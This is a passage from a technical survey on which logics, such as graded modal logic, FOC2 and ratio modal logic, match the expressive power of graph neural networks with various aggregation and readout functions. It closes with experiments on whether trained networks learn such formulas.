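The theorem is easy to prove for graphs that have no loops and exactly one edge between any two nodes. Every two-step walk in such a graph visits three different nodes. Any three nodes form either a linear order, which contains one two-step walk, or a cycle, which contains three. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 ways to choose three nodes, so the graph has that many two-step walks plus two for every cycle of length three. The total therefore equals the required n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 exactly when there are no such cycles, which means that the edges are transitive. In the example with eleven nodes, the order has 165 two-step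 walks, and reversing the middle edge creates one cycle and raises the number to 167.

Harary and Moser proved this case in 1966. In general, a graph may also have loops, edges in both directions, and pairs of nodes with no edge between them. For this general case, Funk and Kojelis count the walks by their middle node. A node with *a* predecessors and *b* successors is in the middle of *ab* walks. The total is small if nodes with many successors have few predecessors, but a theorem by Gale and Ryser limits which numbers of successors and predecessors can occur together in one graph. Funk and Kojelis prove that a graph with n nodes and n(n − 1)/2 edges has at least n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 such walks. The total equals this minimum only if the nodes have n − 1, n − 2, …, 0 successors and 0, 1, …, n − 1 predecessors respectively, and only a strict linear order has these numbers.

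Both totals are easy for a network to compute. In the network of Funk and Kojelis, each node aggregates over its successors:

| Layer | What each node computes | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the number 1 | bias |
| 2 | its number of successors | sum over successors |
| | n | readout |
| 3 | the number of edges | readout of the numbers of successors |
| | the number of two-step walks that start at the node | sum of its successors' numbers of successors |
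| | n² and n(n − 1)/2 | readout of n |
| 4 | the total number of two-step walks | readout |
| | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | readout of n² |
| 5 | the two differences, each in both directions | ReLU |
| 6 | the sum of these four values | linear step |

The network computes powers of n without multiplication, since summing n over all n nodes gives n², and summing n² gives n³. The fourth layer then computes n³/6 − n²/2 + n/3, which equals n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. The fifth layer compares the number of edges m with the required number M by computing ReLU(m − M) and ReLU(M − m). Both are 0 if m = M, and otherwise one of them is positive. The layer does the same for the number of walks. The final function returns true if all four values sum to 0. On the cycle of three nodes, the number of edges matches but there are two walks too many, so the sum is 2 and the network returns false.

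Unlike the first network, this one has an architecture that people use. But it has to compare two totals exactly, and both grow like n³. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number only up to 2²⁴, which is 256³. On larger graphs the totals have to be rounded, and with ten thousand nodes the rounding error can be far greater than the difference that reversing an edge makes, which is two walks. The theorem shows what these networks can compute with exact arithmetic, and it does not suggest that training would find the necessary weights.

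For undirected graphs, Funk and Kojelis need a different encoding. The encoding with paths allows several paths from u to w, which would change the number of walks. They instead replace each node v with three nodes: tᵥ for incoming edges, sᵥ for outgoing edges, and iᵥ, which joins the two. An edge from v to u becomes an undirected edge between sᵥ and tᵤ:

```
   directed:      v ------> u

   undirected:    t_v --- i_v --- s_v --- t_u --- i_u --- s_u
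```

Two nodes have at most one edge between them, so no edge of the original graph can occur twice. Simple sum networks can check that the encoding has the correct form and then count edges and walks as before. Again, no FOC2 formula defines the property.

### Limiting what a node can count among its neighbours

Funk and Kojelis also found two conditions under which a logic, *GML with global counting*, again describes exactly the first-order classifiers that readout networks capture. It extends graded modal logic with formulas ∃≥N φ, meaning "at least N nodes anywhere in the graph satisfy φ". For example, it can express "x is red and some node is green" as Red ∧ ∃≥1 Green. Unlike FOC2, it has no quantifier for the non-neighbours of a node.

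One condition is bounded aggregation, meaning that AGG ignores how often a vector occurs beyond some fixed number c. The readout may still be any function:

*Some readout network with bounded aggregation captures a first-order formula if and only if the formula is equivalent to one in GML with global counting.*

Cuenca Grau and colleagues had proved a similar correspondence between logic and networks whose aggregation and readout functions are both bounded. Allowing an arbitrary readout lets networks compute many more properties, such as "the number of green nodes is even", but none of the added properties are first-order.

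With bounded aggregation, the network cannot compute some FOC2 formulas, such as "some blue node is not joined to x". Take a graph with a hundred red and a hundred blue nodes and an edge between every red node and every blue node. Form a second graph by pairing each red node with a different blue node and removing the edge between each pair. The formula is false at the red nodes of the first graph and true at those of the second. But if c is at most 99, AGG cannot distinguish a hundred neighbours of one colour from ninety-nine. In every layer, all red nodes in both graphs therefore have the same vector, as do all blue nodes. The readout receives a hundred of each in both graphs, so the network gives the same output at the red nodes of both. For larger c, the same argument works with more than c nodes of each colour.

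To build a network for a formula of GML with global counting, one can use the recipe for graded modal logic with a capped sum and add a readout for ∃≥N. The converse is harder. Otto's proof for local networks adds copies of parts of the graph, but this changes the number of nodes of each kind, and an arbitrary readout can detect that. Funk and Kojelis keep the nodes and rearrange the edges instead. Their proof uses directed graphs in which nodes aggregate over their successors, and the capped trees from Otto's proof, now of depth L for a network with L layers:

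1. *Find what the network can distinguish.* It gives the same answer at two nodes if they have the same capped tree and each capped tree occurs equally often in both graphs. A first-order formula φ that the network captures must do the same.
2. *Rearrange the edges.* If v has an edge to w but not to w′, and both have the same capped tree, redirecting the edge to w′ leaves every capped tree unchanged. If v already has edges to c nodes with the same capped tree, adding an edge to another such node changes nothing either. With these two moves, one can make all nodes with the same capped tree have the same successors.
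3. *Bound the global counts.* In such regular graphs, a formula with q nested quantifiers cannot notice how often a capped tree occurs beyond q + c − 1 times. Rearranging the edges did not affect the truth of φ, so this also holds in the original graphs.
4. *Write the formula.* Only finitely many combinations of capped trees and bounded counts remain. A formula of GML with global counting describes each of them, and φ is equivalent to a disjunction of these descriptions.

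This result depends on the number of layers being fixed. In the order on eleven nodes, each round of the bounded test separated a few more nodes from the middle, and with enough rounds it would separate them all. Capped counting can therefore identify strict linear orders if the number of rounds can grow with the graph.

### Graphs of bounded degree

The other condition concerns the graphs instead of the network. The degree of a node is its number of neighbours. If no node has a degree above some fixed c, then no vector occurs more than c times among a node's neighbours, so every aggregation function behaves like a bounded one. Funk and Kojelis obtain the following theorem, in which the graphs may have any number of nodes:

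*On graphs of bounded degree, some readout network captures a first-order formula if and only if the formula is equivalent, on these graphs, to one in GML with global counting.*

To apply the theorem on bounded aggregation, they need to move from graphs of bounded degree to all graphs. Funk and Kojelis, in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout (Extended Summary)*, use the fact that the logic can express the degree bound itself:

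¬∃≥1 ◇≥c+1 ⊤

This condition means that no node has more than c neighbours. Suppose a network captures φ on the graphs that satisfy it. We can cap the network's aggregation without changing its answers on these graphs, and add a part that checks the condition. The new network captures "φ and the degree is at most c" on all graphs, so the theorem on bounded aggregation gives a formula for this property.

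FOC2 includes GML with global counting and can also count non-neighbours. On undirected graphs of bounded degree, this makes no difference. As before, one can count the non-neighbours that satisfy φ by subtracting the neighbours that do from the total. Here the number of such neighbours can only be 0, 1, …, c, so a formula can list all the cases. For c = 3, "at least one non-neighbour satisfies φ" becomes

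(◇=0 φ ∧ ∃≥1 φ) ∨ (◇=1 φ ∧ ∃≥2 φ) ∨ (◇=2 φ ∧ ∃≥3 φ) ∨ (◇=3 φ ∧ ∃≥4 φ)

In the five-node graph from the previous section, no node has more than three neighbours, and only node a has at least two blue neighbours. Let φ be ◇≥2 Blue. At d, no neighbour satisfies φ but one node in the graph does, so the first case applies and the formula is true. At f, the neighbour a satisfies φ, so the formula is true only if a second node also satisfies φ. No other node does, so the formula is false. The readout network computed the same answers by subtraction.

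To leave out x, we raise the number in ∃≥ by one whenever φ holds at x. The same adjustment works for "all nodes except x", so formulas of GML with global counting can replace all the quantifiers of EMLC, the modal form of FOC2. Without a degree bound, the list of cases would be infinite, just as strict linear orders require an infinitely long formula in FOC2.

The answer to the original question is yes for undirected graphs of bounded degree. On these graphs, FOC2 and GML with global counting are equally expressive, and both match the first-order classifiers that readout networks capture. On directed graphs, the theorem bounds only the number of successors, while FOC2 can also count predecessors. Many datasets meet the bounded-degree condition. Funk and Kojelis mention molecules and road networks, where a node rarely has more than a few neighbours. Social networks are different because some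 people have very many contacts.

### What remains open for sum networks

To express first-order properties beyond FOC2, a network needs both a readout and unbounded counting among neighbours. Funk and Kojelis leave open the case where a network's sum over neighbours is unbounded but its global sum is bounded. Nobody has found a logic that matches sum networks with an unbounded readout on all graphs, even for first-order properties alone.

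Hauke and Wałęga (2026) show in *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* that if AGG, READ and COM can be any functions, readout networks compute exactly the properties that infinitely long FOC2 formulas of finite depth can express. This remains true if AGG and READ must be sums, but not if COM must also be a linear step with rational weights followed by ReLU. There are only countably many such networks, but infinitely long FOC2 formulas can express every property of the form "the number of nodes belongs to S", and there are uncountably many of these, one for each set S of whole numbers.

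There are only countably many first-order formulas, so this comparison does not determine which first-order properties, if any, the simple networks lose. Simple local networks are known to lose none, because sums and ReLU suffice for all of graded modal logic. The known first-order properties outside FOC2 that readout networks can compute are strict linear orders and their encodings, and simple sum networks can compute these too.

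Grohe used FO+C, a logic that extends first-order logic with arithmetic on counts, to prove an upper bound for sum networks with a readout. Funk and Kojelis suggest it as a starting point for an exact match. Even without a readout, an exact logical description of the properties that ReLU sum networks compute is still an open problem, according to Lutz (2026) in *The Logical Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*. Lutz gives "x has as many two-step paths to green nodes as to red nodes" as an example of a property the description would have to cover.

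## How the choice of aggregation changes the matching logic

No local network computes a first-order property outside graded modal logic, whatever its aggregation function, and networks that use sums compute everything inside it. Other common functions discard information that a sum keeps. In the following four graphs, a red node v has only red and blue neighbours, which have no other neighbours themselves:

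| Neighbours of v | Sum | Sum of the two largest values | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| 1 red, 2 blue | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |
| 2 red, 2 blue | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| 3 red, 3 blue | (3, 3) | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |

The sum separates all four graphs. Adding only the two largest values in each coordinate gives the last two graphs the same result. The mean separates only the second graph from the others, because one blue neighbour out of two gives the same mean as two out of four. The maximum separates none of them. More layers do not help, since the neighbours receive nothing except v's own vector.

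### Bounded aggregation and maximum

Cuenca Grau and colleagues call bounded aggregation k-bounded if it caps counts at k. The sum of the k largest values is k-bounded. The maximum is 1-bounded, so it ignores multiplicity altogether. Sum and mean are not k-bounded for any k. For local networks, the paper proves two exact matches:

*Local networks with bounded aggregation compute exactly the classifiers of graded modal logic. Those with 1-bounded aggregation compute exactly the classifiers of modal logic.*

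*Modal logic* is graded modal logic without counting. Its only quantifier is ◇, where ◇φ means "some neighbour satisfies φ", and □φ abbreviates ¬◇¬φ, which means "every neighbour satisfies φ". For modal formulas, the recipe from the earlier section also works with a maximum in place of the sum.

Unlike the theorem of Barceló and colleagues, these matches need no assumption that the network computes a first-order property. The reason is that a bounded network produces only finitely many different vectors, even over infinitely many graphs. If at most s vectors can occur before a layer, then at most s(k + 1)^s can occur after it, because each node has one of s vectors itself and sees each of the s vectors 0, 1, …, or "k or more" times among its neighbours. For two colours, this gives:

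| | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 2 | 8 | 2,048 |
| k = 2 | 2 | 18 | about 7 billion |

The network's answer thus depends only on a capped tree, so a finite disjunction can express it, as at the end of Otto's proof. The number of layers bounds the formula's depth and the cap bounds its counting. The second row of the table also shows how large such a disjunction can become. Cuenca Grau and colleagues leave tight bounds on its size to future work.

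Their descriptions of capped trees correct an error in Otto's. A red node whose only neighbour is red satisfies Red ∧ ◇≥1 Red ∧ ¬◇≥2 Red, but so does a red node with one red and one blue neighbour, because the formula restricts only the number of red neighbours. The description also needs ¬◇¬Red, "no neighbour of any other kind".

*Expressive Power of Deep Homomorphism Networks over Relational Databases* (2026) notes that on graphs of bounded degree, local sum networks also match graded modal logic for all classifiers.

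### Bounded networks that see the whole graph

The same method works for networks with a readout. If both AGG and READ are bounded, the networks match GML with global counting. If both are 1-bounded, they match modal logic extended with "some node anywhere satisfies φ".

Neither kind of network can compute all of FOC2, because subtracting the neighbours from the total no longer works when both counts are capped. Cuenca Grau and colleagues therefore replace the readout with a separate aggregate over non-neighbours:

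h′(v) = COM( h(v), AGG{ h(u) : u is a neighbour of v }, AGG′{ h(u) : u is neither v nor a neighbour of v } )

This layer separately processes the three blocks used in the modal form of FOC2. The network counts the members of a larger set by adding the counts for its blocks, which also works when the counts are capped. The paper proves that these networks compute exactly the FOC2 classifiers if AGG and AGG′ are bounded. If both are 1-bounded, the networks compute exactly the classifiers of FO2, the two-variable logic without counting.

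Three small graphs, in which all nodes are grey, show the differences:

```
   (1)  o --- o        (2)  o --- o        (3)     o

/ \
                            o --- o              o---o
```

A network with 1-bounded aggregation and readout cannot separate any of the three graphs, because every node is grey and has a grey neighbour. Aggregating over non-neighbours separates graph 2 from the other two, since only its nodes have non-neighbours. To separate graphs 1 and 3, a network must count to two, which is also why FO2 cannot separate them.

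FOC2 therefore has an exactly matching architecture, although not the one Barceló and colleagues asked about. The match depends on the cap, which prevents the networks from recognising strict linear orders. Readout networks with unbounded sums can recognise them.

### Mean aggregation on graphs of a fixed size

Many practical systems average over neighbours, including GraphSAGE and PinSAGE, Pinterest's recommender. In *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, Schönherr and Lutz show what these networks lose. Replace every node of a graph with c copies, and join two copies whenever their originals were neighbours. Each copy then has c times as many neighbours with each vector as its original had, so the mean does not change, and by induction every vector in the network stays the same. For example, two copies of each node turn a single edge between a red and a blue node into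 a cycle of four nodes with alternating colours:

```
   red --- blue               red --- blue
                               |       |
                              blue --- red
```

A red node has one blue neighbour in the first graph and two in the second, but any mean network produces the same output for it in both, so no mean network can compute "at least two blue neighbours".

Mean networks can compute proportions. *Ratio modal logic* has the operators ◇≥r and ◇>r. The formula ◇≥r φ is true at a node when at least a fraction r of its neighbours satisfy φ, and ◇>r φ is true when more than a fraction r do. For instance, ◇>1/2 Blue means that more than half of the neighbours are blue, which no first-order formula can express. Schönherr and Lutz prove that mean networks have the same expressive power as ratio modal logic in the non-uniform setting, which allows a different network and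 a different formula for each number of nodes.

On graphs with at most 11 nodes, for example, a node has at most 10 neighbours. The smallest possible fraction above 1/2 is then 5/9. If m is the proportion of blue neighbours, a layer can compute ◇>1/2 Blue as

σ(18m − 9)

This is 0 for m = 1/2 and 1 for m = 5/9. But it is only about 0.82 when 6 of 11 neighbours are blue, so larger graphs need larger weights.

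In the non-uniform setting, maximum networks match modal logic, and sum networks match graded modal logic. Ratio modal logic lies strictly between these two logics in expressive power. On graphs of one fixed size, a graded formula can replace ◇>1/2 Blue by listing the possible numbers of neighbours. Over graphs of all sizes, neither ratio modal logic nor graded modal logic can express everything the other can.

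### Mean aggregation on graphs of every size

A single network that must work on graphs of every size can still compute ◇>1/2 Blue by comparing m with 1/2 at the end, but it may be unable to compute a statement with another nested inside it. Schönherr and Lutz prove that a mean network cannot compute "more than half of x's neighbours have more than half of their neighbours blue" if its combination functions are continuous and its final function compares a number with a threshold. Most practical networks meet both conditions.

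Some first-order properties are also out of reach, such as ◇□ Blue, "some neighbour has only blue neighbours". The graphs here are directed, and a node's neighbours are its successors, as in Otto's proof. Suppose a continuous mean network did compute this property, returning true when its output is greater than t:

1. Let v have a single neighbour u, and let u have c blue neighbours and no others. The formula is true at v, so the output there is greater than t. It is the same for every c, because the average of c equal vectors doesn't depend on c.
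2. Give u one additional red neighbour. The formula becomes false, but the red node's share of the average is only 1/(c + 1). By continuity, the output at v approaches its old value as c grows.
3. For large enough c, the output is therefore still greater than t, and the network wrongly returns true.

Counting an output of exactly t as true does not help either. Let v have c neighbours that each have a single red neighbour. The formula is false, so the output is below t. Adding one neighbour of v that has a single blue neighbour makes the formula true, but for large c the output stays below t.

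The logic that remains is *alternation-free modal logic*. It has no formulas that mix ◇ and □, and it allows ¬ only in front of colours. (Formulas of either kind may also state whether a node has any neighbours.) The theorem is:

*Some mean network with continuous combination functions and a final threshold captures a first-order formula if and only if the formula is equivalent to one in alternation-free modal logic.*

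To compute a formula with only ◇, the network represents false by 0 and true by any positive number. An average of non-negative numbers is positive exactly when at least one of them is, so the network can use the average as the value of ◇ without correction, however small it is. For ∧, the network can take the smaller of two values, x − ReLU(x − y). For a formula with only □, it computes the formula's negation this way and returns true if the result is 0. The theorem also holds for the sigmoid, with false represented by 1/2 and true by any larger number, even though sigmoid networks with sum aggregation cannot compute all graded modal formulas.

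Mean networks can compute everything that maximum networks can on graphs of one size, but when the same network must work on graphs of all sizes, continuous mean networks compute strictly fewer first-order properties than maximum networks. If one neighbour in a thousand is blue, the maximum is 1 but the mean is 0.001, and a continuous function cannot map every such small positive mean to 1 and still map 0 to 0.

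The result depends on both conditions. Mean networks with a step function as activation can compute all of ratio modal logic on graphs of every size, and the first-order properties they can compute are exactly those of modal logic. Mean networks can also compute all of modal logic if the combination functions stay continuous but the final function is unrestricted. The proof for this second case represents true by irrational numbers and false by rational ones, so it has little relevance to practical networks.

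No known logic exactly matches continuous mean networks once properties outside first-order logic are included. For example, a simple continuous mean network can compute whether a node has more red than blue neighbours by subtracting two averages, but ratio modal logic cannot express this property. A later section describes how to extract rules from mean networks.

Averaging also limits a readout. Funk and Kojelis cite a 2026 result by Ahvonen and colleagues that the first-order properties expressible by networks with a mean readout are exactly those definable in graded modal logic extended with "some node anywhere satisfies φ". This logic cannot count nodes across the whole graph.

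### Marking one node

Mean networks regain much of this counting ability on graphs in which exactly one node is marked, for instance the node to be classified. Sälzer, Bergsträßer and Lin (2026) consider this case in *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks*. The average of the mark over all n nodes is 1/n, so a mean readout determines the size of the graph. The copying argument no longer applies, because copying the graph would also copy the marked node.

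If one node is marked, a network can compare products of counts. Suppose a graph with n nodes has b blue and r red nodes, and we want to know whether b² > r. A first readout gives b/n and r/n. The blue nodes then keep the value b/n and all others set it to 0, so the next readout averages b copies of b/n over n nodes and gives b²/n². Only the marked node keeps r/n, so the same readout gives r/n² for the red count. The network then compares these two numbers. A ReLU can do the step that keeps a value x at some nodes and sets it to 0 at the others. Let m be 1 at the nodes that keep x and 0 elsewhere. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x + m − 1) is x if m = 1 and 0 if m = 0.

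Sälzer and colleagues prove that mean networks can check polynomial conditions of this kind on the whole graph. For conditions on a node's neighbours, they also assume that the marked node is its own neighbour, and that either all nodes have equally many neighbours or the network can use sums or maxima as well. Nested conditions require tree-like graphs.

### Answers that survive changes to the graph

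Restrictions on the weights also change the matching logic. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau study this by asking which properties a local network can compute if its true answers stay true whenever the graph changes in a certain way. In their setting, a node may have several colours or none, so one can add a colour without removing another.

| Changes that keep every true answer true | Matching logic | Matching architecture |
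|---|---|---|
| Adding nodes, with any edges to them | graded modal logic with ¬ only in front of colours | monotonic layers after a layer that transforms each node's own vector |
| Also adding edges and colours to existing nodes | graded modal logic without ¬ | monotonic layers |
| Also merging nodes that are not neighbours | modal logic without ¬ | monotonic layers with maximum |

All three logics include ∧ and ∨, but none includes □ as an abbreviation, because that requires ¬ in front of ◇. A layer is monotonic if larger inputs or more neighbours never make its output smaller.

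These matches hold for all classifiers, with any aggregation function and without assuming a first-order property. For example, consider the property that the number of red neighbours times the number of blue neighbours is at least 6. This involves multiplication, but adding nodes, edges or colours can never make it false. It is therefore enough to list the smallest pairs of counts that satisfy it, which are (1, 6), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (6, 1):

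(◇≥1 Red ∧ ◇≥6 Blue) ∨ (◇≥2 Red ∧ ◇≥3 Blue) ∨ (◇≥3 Red ∧ ◇≥2 Blue) ∨ (◇≥6 Red ∧ ◇≥1 Blue)

The general proof does the same with unravellings. Of the trees on which the network returns true, it keeps only the minimal ones, which contain no smaller such tree. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau prove that there are only finitely many minimal trees of bounded height, so a finite disjunction can describe them. If the height is unbounded, there can be infinitely many, so the proof depends on the fixed number of layers. A property such as "twice as many red neighbours as blue" still has no finite formula, because adding a neighbour can make it false.

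A network that uses ReLU with sums or maxima is monotonic if its weight matrices are non-negative. The recipe for graded modal logic already has non-negative matrices except in the columns for ¬, so formulas without ¬ produce monotonic networks. Conversely, every monotonic network is equivalent to one with non-negative matrices, so requiring non-negative matrices makes networks no less expressive than requiring monotonicity.

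Merging nodes can still change the answer of a monotonic network that uses sums. In *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes*, Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026) give the example of a node v with two neighbours, all with the value 1. The network adds v's value to the sum of its neighbours' values and returns true if the total is at least 3, so it returns true at v. Merging the two neighbours reduces the total to 2, and the answer becomes false. If the network uses the maximum of the neighbours' values instead of their sum, the total is 2 in both graphs.

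Non-negative weights do not make a mean network monotonic. If a node's only neighbour has the value 1, the mean is 1. Adding a neighbour with the value 0 lowers the mean to 1/2.

### A general scheme for matching logics

Most proofs of exact matches in this area follow the same plan, which *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (Luo and Virtema, 2026) turns into a general theorem. The proofs define a version of the WL test that receives the same information as a network layer, and show that nodes with the same colour get the same vector. If the network caps its counts, only finitely many colours are possible after a fixed number of rounds. The proofs then give a formula for each colour and, for the converse, construct a network for each formula.

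Luo and Virtema cover many architectures at once by letting a node aggregate over all the ways to place a small pattern, called a *template*, in the graph with the pattern's root at that node. A template specifies which of its nodes must be neighbours and which must not be. A single edge gives local networks, and an edge together with a non-edge gives the networks of Cuenca Grau and colleagues that aggregate over non-neighbours.

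The matching logic has an operator ⟨T⟩≥j for each template T. The formula ⟨T⟩≥j(φ₁, …, φₙ) holds at a node x if there are at least j ways to place T with its root at x so that its other nodes satisfy φ₁, …, φₙ respectively. If T is a triangle, ⟨T⟩≥1(Blue, Blue) holds at x if x lies on a triangle whose other two nodes are blue. Neither local networks nor ordinary readout networks can compute this. Each triangle through x allows two placements, one for each order of its other two nodes, so ⟨T⟩≥3(⊤, ⊤) holds at x exactly when x lies on at least two triangles.

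Luo and Virtema prove that for any finite set of templates, the networks with capped counts compute exactly the classifiers definable in this logic. Without the cap, the match can fail even among first-order classifiers, as strict linear orders again show.

*Expressive Power of Deep Homomorphism Networks over Relational Databases* studies related networks, in which several nodes of a pattern can map to the same node of the graph. With maximum aggregation, these networks have the same expressive power as a fragment of first-order logic that allows negation only of formulas with at most one free variable. With sum aggregation, they can compute first-order properties that this fragment cannot express even when extended with counting.

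### Architectures and their logics

In the table below, "all" means that the match covers every classifier the networks compute, and "first-order" means that it covers only those that some first-order formula expresses. For sum networks, matches beyond first-order logic require logics with arithmetic, which a later section describes.

| Architecture | Matching logic | Scope of the match |
|---|---|---|
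| Local, sum | graded modal logic | first-order; all on graphs of bounded degree |
| Local, bounded aggregation | graded modal logic | all |
| Local, maximum | modal logic | all |
| Local, mean, separate network for each graph size | ratio modal logic | all |
| Local, mean, continuous COM and final threshold | alternation-free modal logic | first-order |
| Local, mean, any COM | modal logic | first-order |
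| Local, monotonic | graded modal logic without ¬ | all |
| Local, monotonic, maximum | modal logic without ¬ | all |
| Bounded aggregation and readout | GML with global counting | all |
| Bounded aggregation, any readout | GML with global counting | first-order |
| Maximum for aggregation and readout | modal logic with "some node anywhere" | all |
| Bounded aggregation over neighbours and non-neighbours | FOC2 | all |
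| Maximum over neighbours and non-neighbours | FO2 | all |
| Templates with capped counts | graded modal logic with template operators | all |
| Sum for aggregation and readout | unknown, but more than FOC2 on undirected graphs | – |

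## Whether trained networks learn the formulas they could compute

The matches between networks and logics say which formulas some choice of weights can compute. Training does not choose weights by a recipe. It starts from random ones and changes them in small steps that reduce the error on labelled examples, a method called gradient descent. This leaves three claims to keep apart:

- *Expressible*: some weights make the network agree with the formula on every graph.
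- *Learned*: training finds weights that agree with the formula on graphs like those in the training data.
- *Generalising*: the trained network also agrees with the formula on larger graphs.

A network that can compute a formula may not learn it in training, and one that fits the training graphs may still fail on larger ones. A network can also score well on a formula it cannot express, if the test graphs contain few of the nodes where it must fail. Experimenters therefore compare accuracy on the training graphs, on new graphs of the same size and on larger ones. If a network that could compute the formula misclassifies training nodes, training has not found the right weights. If it classifies every training node correctly but fails on larger graphs, training has found weights that fit the training graphs without computing the formula.

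### Red nodes in graphs with a blue node

Barceló and colleagues tested their theorems with the formula "x is red and some node is blue". They trained networks on 5,000 graphs with 50 to 100 nodes and tested them on 500 graphs of the same size and 500 with 100 to 200 nodes. Half of the graphs in each set had no blue node, and the others usually had fewer than five. At least a quarter of the nodes in every graph were red. Some datasets consisted of line graphs, with the blue nodes in one half of the line and the red nodes in the other. The rest consisted of random graphs with between one and two edges per node. The table gives the percentage of nodes that each network classified correctly, for the best choice of aggregation and combination functions:

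| Network | Line: training | Line: same size | Line: larger | Random: training | Random: same size | Random: larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 local layers | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| 7 local layers | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 95.8 |
| 7 GIN layers | 86.3 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| 1 readout layer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A single readout layer learned the formula and generalised. The local networks scored surprisingly well, given the earlier result that no local network captures this formula. But the formula was true at only about 18 of 75 nodes on average, so a network that always returned false would score 76%. Returning true at every red node can do better, because it is wrong only at red nodes in graphs without a blue one. If a quarter of the nodes in those graphs are red, this rule is wrong at one node in eight overall and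 scores 87.5%. A network can thus come close to 89% on line graphs without any information about blue nodes.

On random graphs, a blue node is often within seven steps, and more edges make the distances shorter. On the larger test graphs, networks with seven local layers reached 94.6% accuracy with 20% more edges than nodes, 98.1% with 50% more and 99.5% with twice as many edges as nodes. With two local layers, accuracy never exceeded 82% on these graphs. One graph with the blue node out of reach is enough for the impossibility proof, but such cases were rare in the densest test sets.

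Xu and colleagues designed GIN, a local architecture, to separate as many nodes as the WL test does, but this power evidently did not make it easier to train. GIN did much worse on random graphs than the simpler local networks. On the densest graphs, increasing its layers from five to seven lowered its accuracy on new graphs of the same size from 84.4% to 78.8%, although the extra layers let information travel further.

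### Nested statements about non-neighbours

A second experiment used formulas that count non-neighbours:

- Depth 1: between 8 and 10 blue nodes are not joined to x.
- Depth 2: between 10 and 20 nodes that satisfy the depth-1 formula are not joined to x.
- Depth 3: between 10 and 30 nodes that satisfy the depth-2 formula are not joined to x.

Suitable weights are easy to write down. A readout layer obtains the number m of blue non-neighbours by subtraction, as before, and a small feed-forward network then computes

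ReLU(m − 7) − ReLU(m − 8) − ReLU(m − 10) + ReLU(m − 11)

This is 1 if m is 8, 9 or 10, and 0 for every other whole number. One such layer per level of nesting is enough, so three readout layers can compute all three formulas.

The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and about seven edges per node, and the larger test graphs had 51 to 60 nodes. Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent on training graphs, new graphs of the same size and larger graphs. The last row, calculated from the share of true nodes in each set, is the score for giving every node the more common answer:

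| Network | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local layers only | 83.9 / 82.6 / 67.1 | 69.4 / 69.5 / 66.7 | 65.7 / 63.6 / 63.2 |
| 1 readout layer | 100 / 100 / 100 | 82.7 / 83.4 / 72.6 | 76.0 / 76.2 / 77.3 |
| 2 readout layers | 100 / 100 / 100 | 89.5 / 89.7 / 77.0 | 80.0 / 79.9 / 77.1 |
| 3 readout layers | 100 / 100 / 100 | 90.3 / 90.2 / 83.6 | 81.7 / 80.2 / 74.8 |
| 2 layers, readout only in the last | 100 / 100 / 100 | 86.3 / 86.0 / 69.4 | 78.8 / 77.5 / 77.0 |
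| 3 layers, readout only in the last | 100 / 100 / 82.5 | 84.0 / 82.3 / 60.4 | 78.7 / 76.7 / 77.1 |
| Same answer everywhere | 53 / 53 / 51 | 63 / 64 / 60 | 57 / 56 / 77 |

With three readout layers, accuracy on new graphs of the same size fell from 100% for the depth-1 formula to 90.2% for the depth-2 formula and 80.2% for the depth-3 formula. The network could have computed the depth-3 formula exactly, yet it misclassified 18% of the nodes it was trained on. Adding layers did not significantly improve accuracy. Barceló and colleagues trained for at most 50 passes through the data and did not tune settings such as the learning rate, so better training might raise these scores.

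The results for depth 3 on larger graphs are weaker than they look. Barceló and colleagues aimed for about half of the nodes to be labelled true, but in this test set only 23% were. A network that always returned false would therefore score 77%, about as much as the best readout networks.

A single readout after the local layers is enough in theory for any FOC2 formula, but at depth 2 it did worse than three readout layers, by 4 percentage points on graphs of the same size and by 14 on larger ones. This is unsurprising, since the known construction with one readout encodes whole trees as products of primes. Even the three-layer version did not fully generalise what it learned. At depth 1, it made no mistakes on graphs with up to 50 nodes but misclassified more than a sixth of the nodes in graphs with 51 to 60.

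Training is imperfect, so a decision tree extracted from a network can match the original FOC2 formula better than the network does, as a later section describes.

### Other tests of learning

In experiments they call preliminary, Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto tested whether an activation function that can express a formula exactly also makes the formula easier to learn. They trained clipped ReLU and sigmoid networks on "every neighbour has at least two neighbours" and "x is red and has a neighbour with both a red and a blue neighbour", using 3,750 graphs of 50 to 2,000 nodes. Only clipped ReLU can express such formulas on graphs of every size, but the two kinds of network had similar errors on test graphs, with a slight advantage for the sigmoid. The recipe relies on the flat parts of clipped ReLU, but these may hinder training because their gradient is zero, and gradient descent needs a nonzero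 gradient to adjust the weights.

The synthetic tests by Chen and Wang, on graphs whose edges change over time, also included formulas for which local layers or a readout suffice. With sum aggregation, the test accuracies in per cent were:

| Formula | Local | Readout | Readout and graph transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two red neighbours at time 1 and a blue neighbour at time 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
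| 10 to 20 nodes that satisfy the formula above are not joined to x at time 2 | 62.3 | 92.4 | 98.8 |

A readout network can compute the second formula without the graph transformation described earlier, but the transformation still raised accuracy from 92.4% to 98.8%. A change to the input can therefore help training even when the network can compute the formula without it. The aggregation function mattered more. On the first formula, networks that used a mean or a maximum scored at most 71%, as one would expect, since neither function can distinguish one red neighbour from two.

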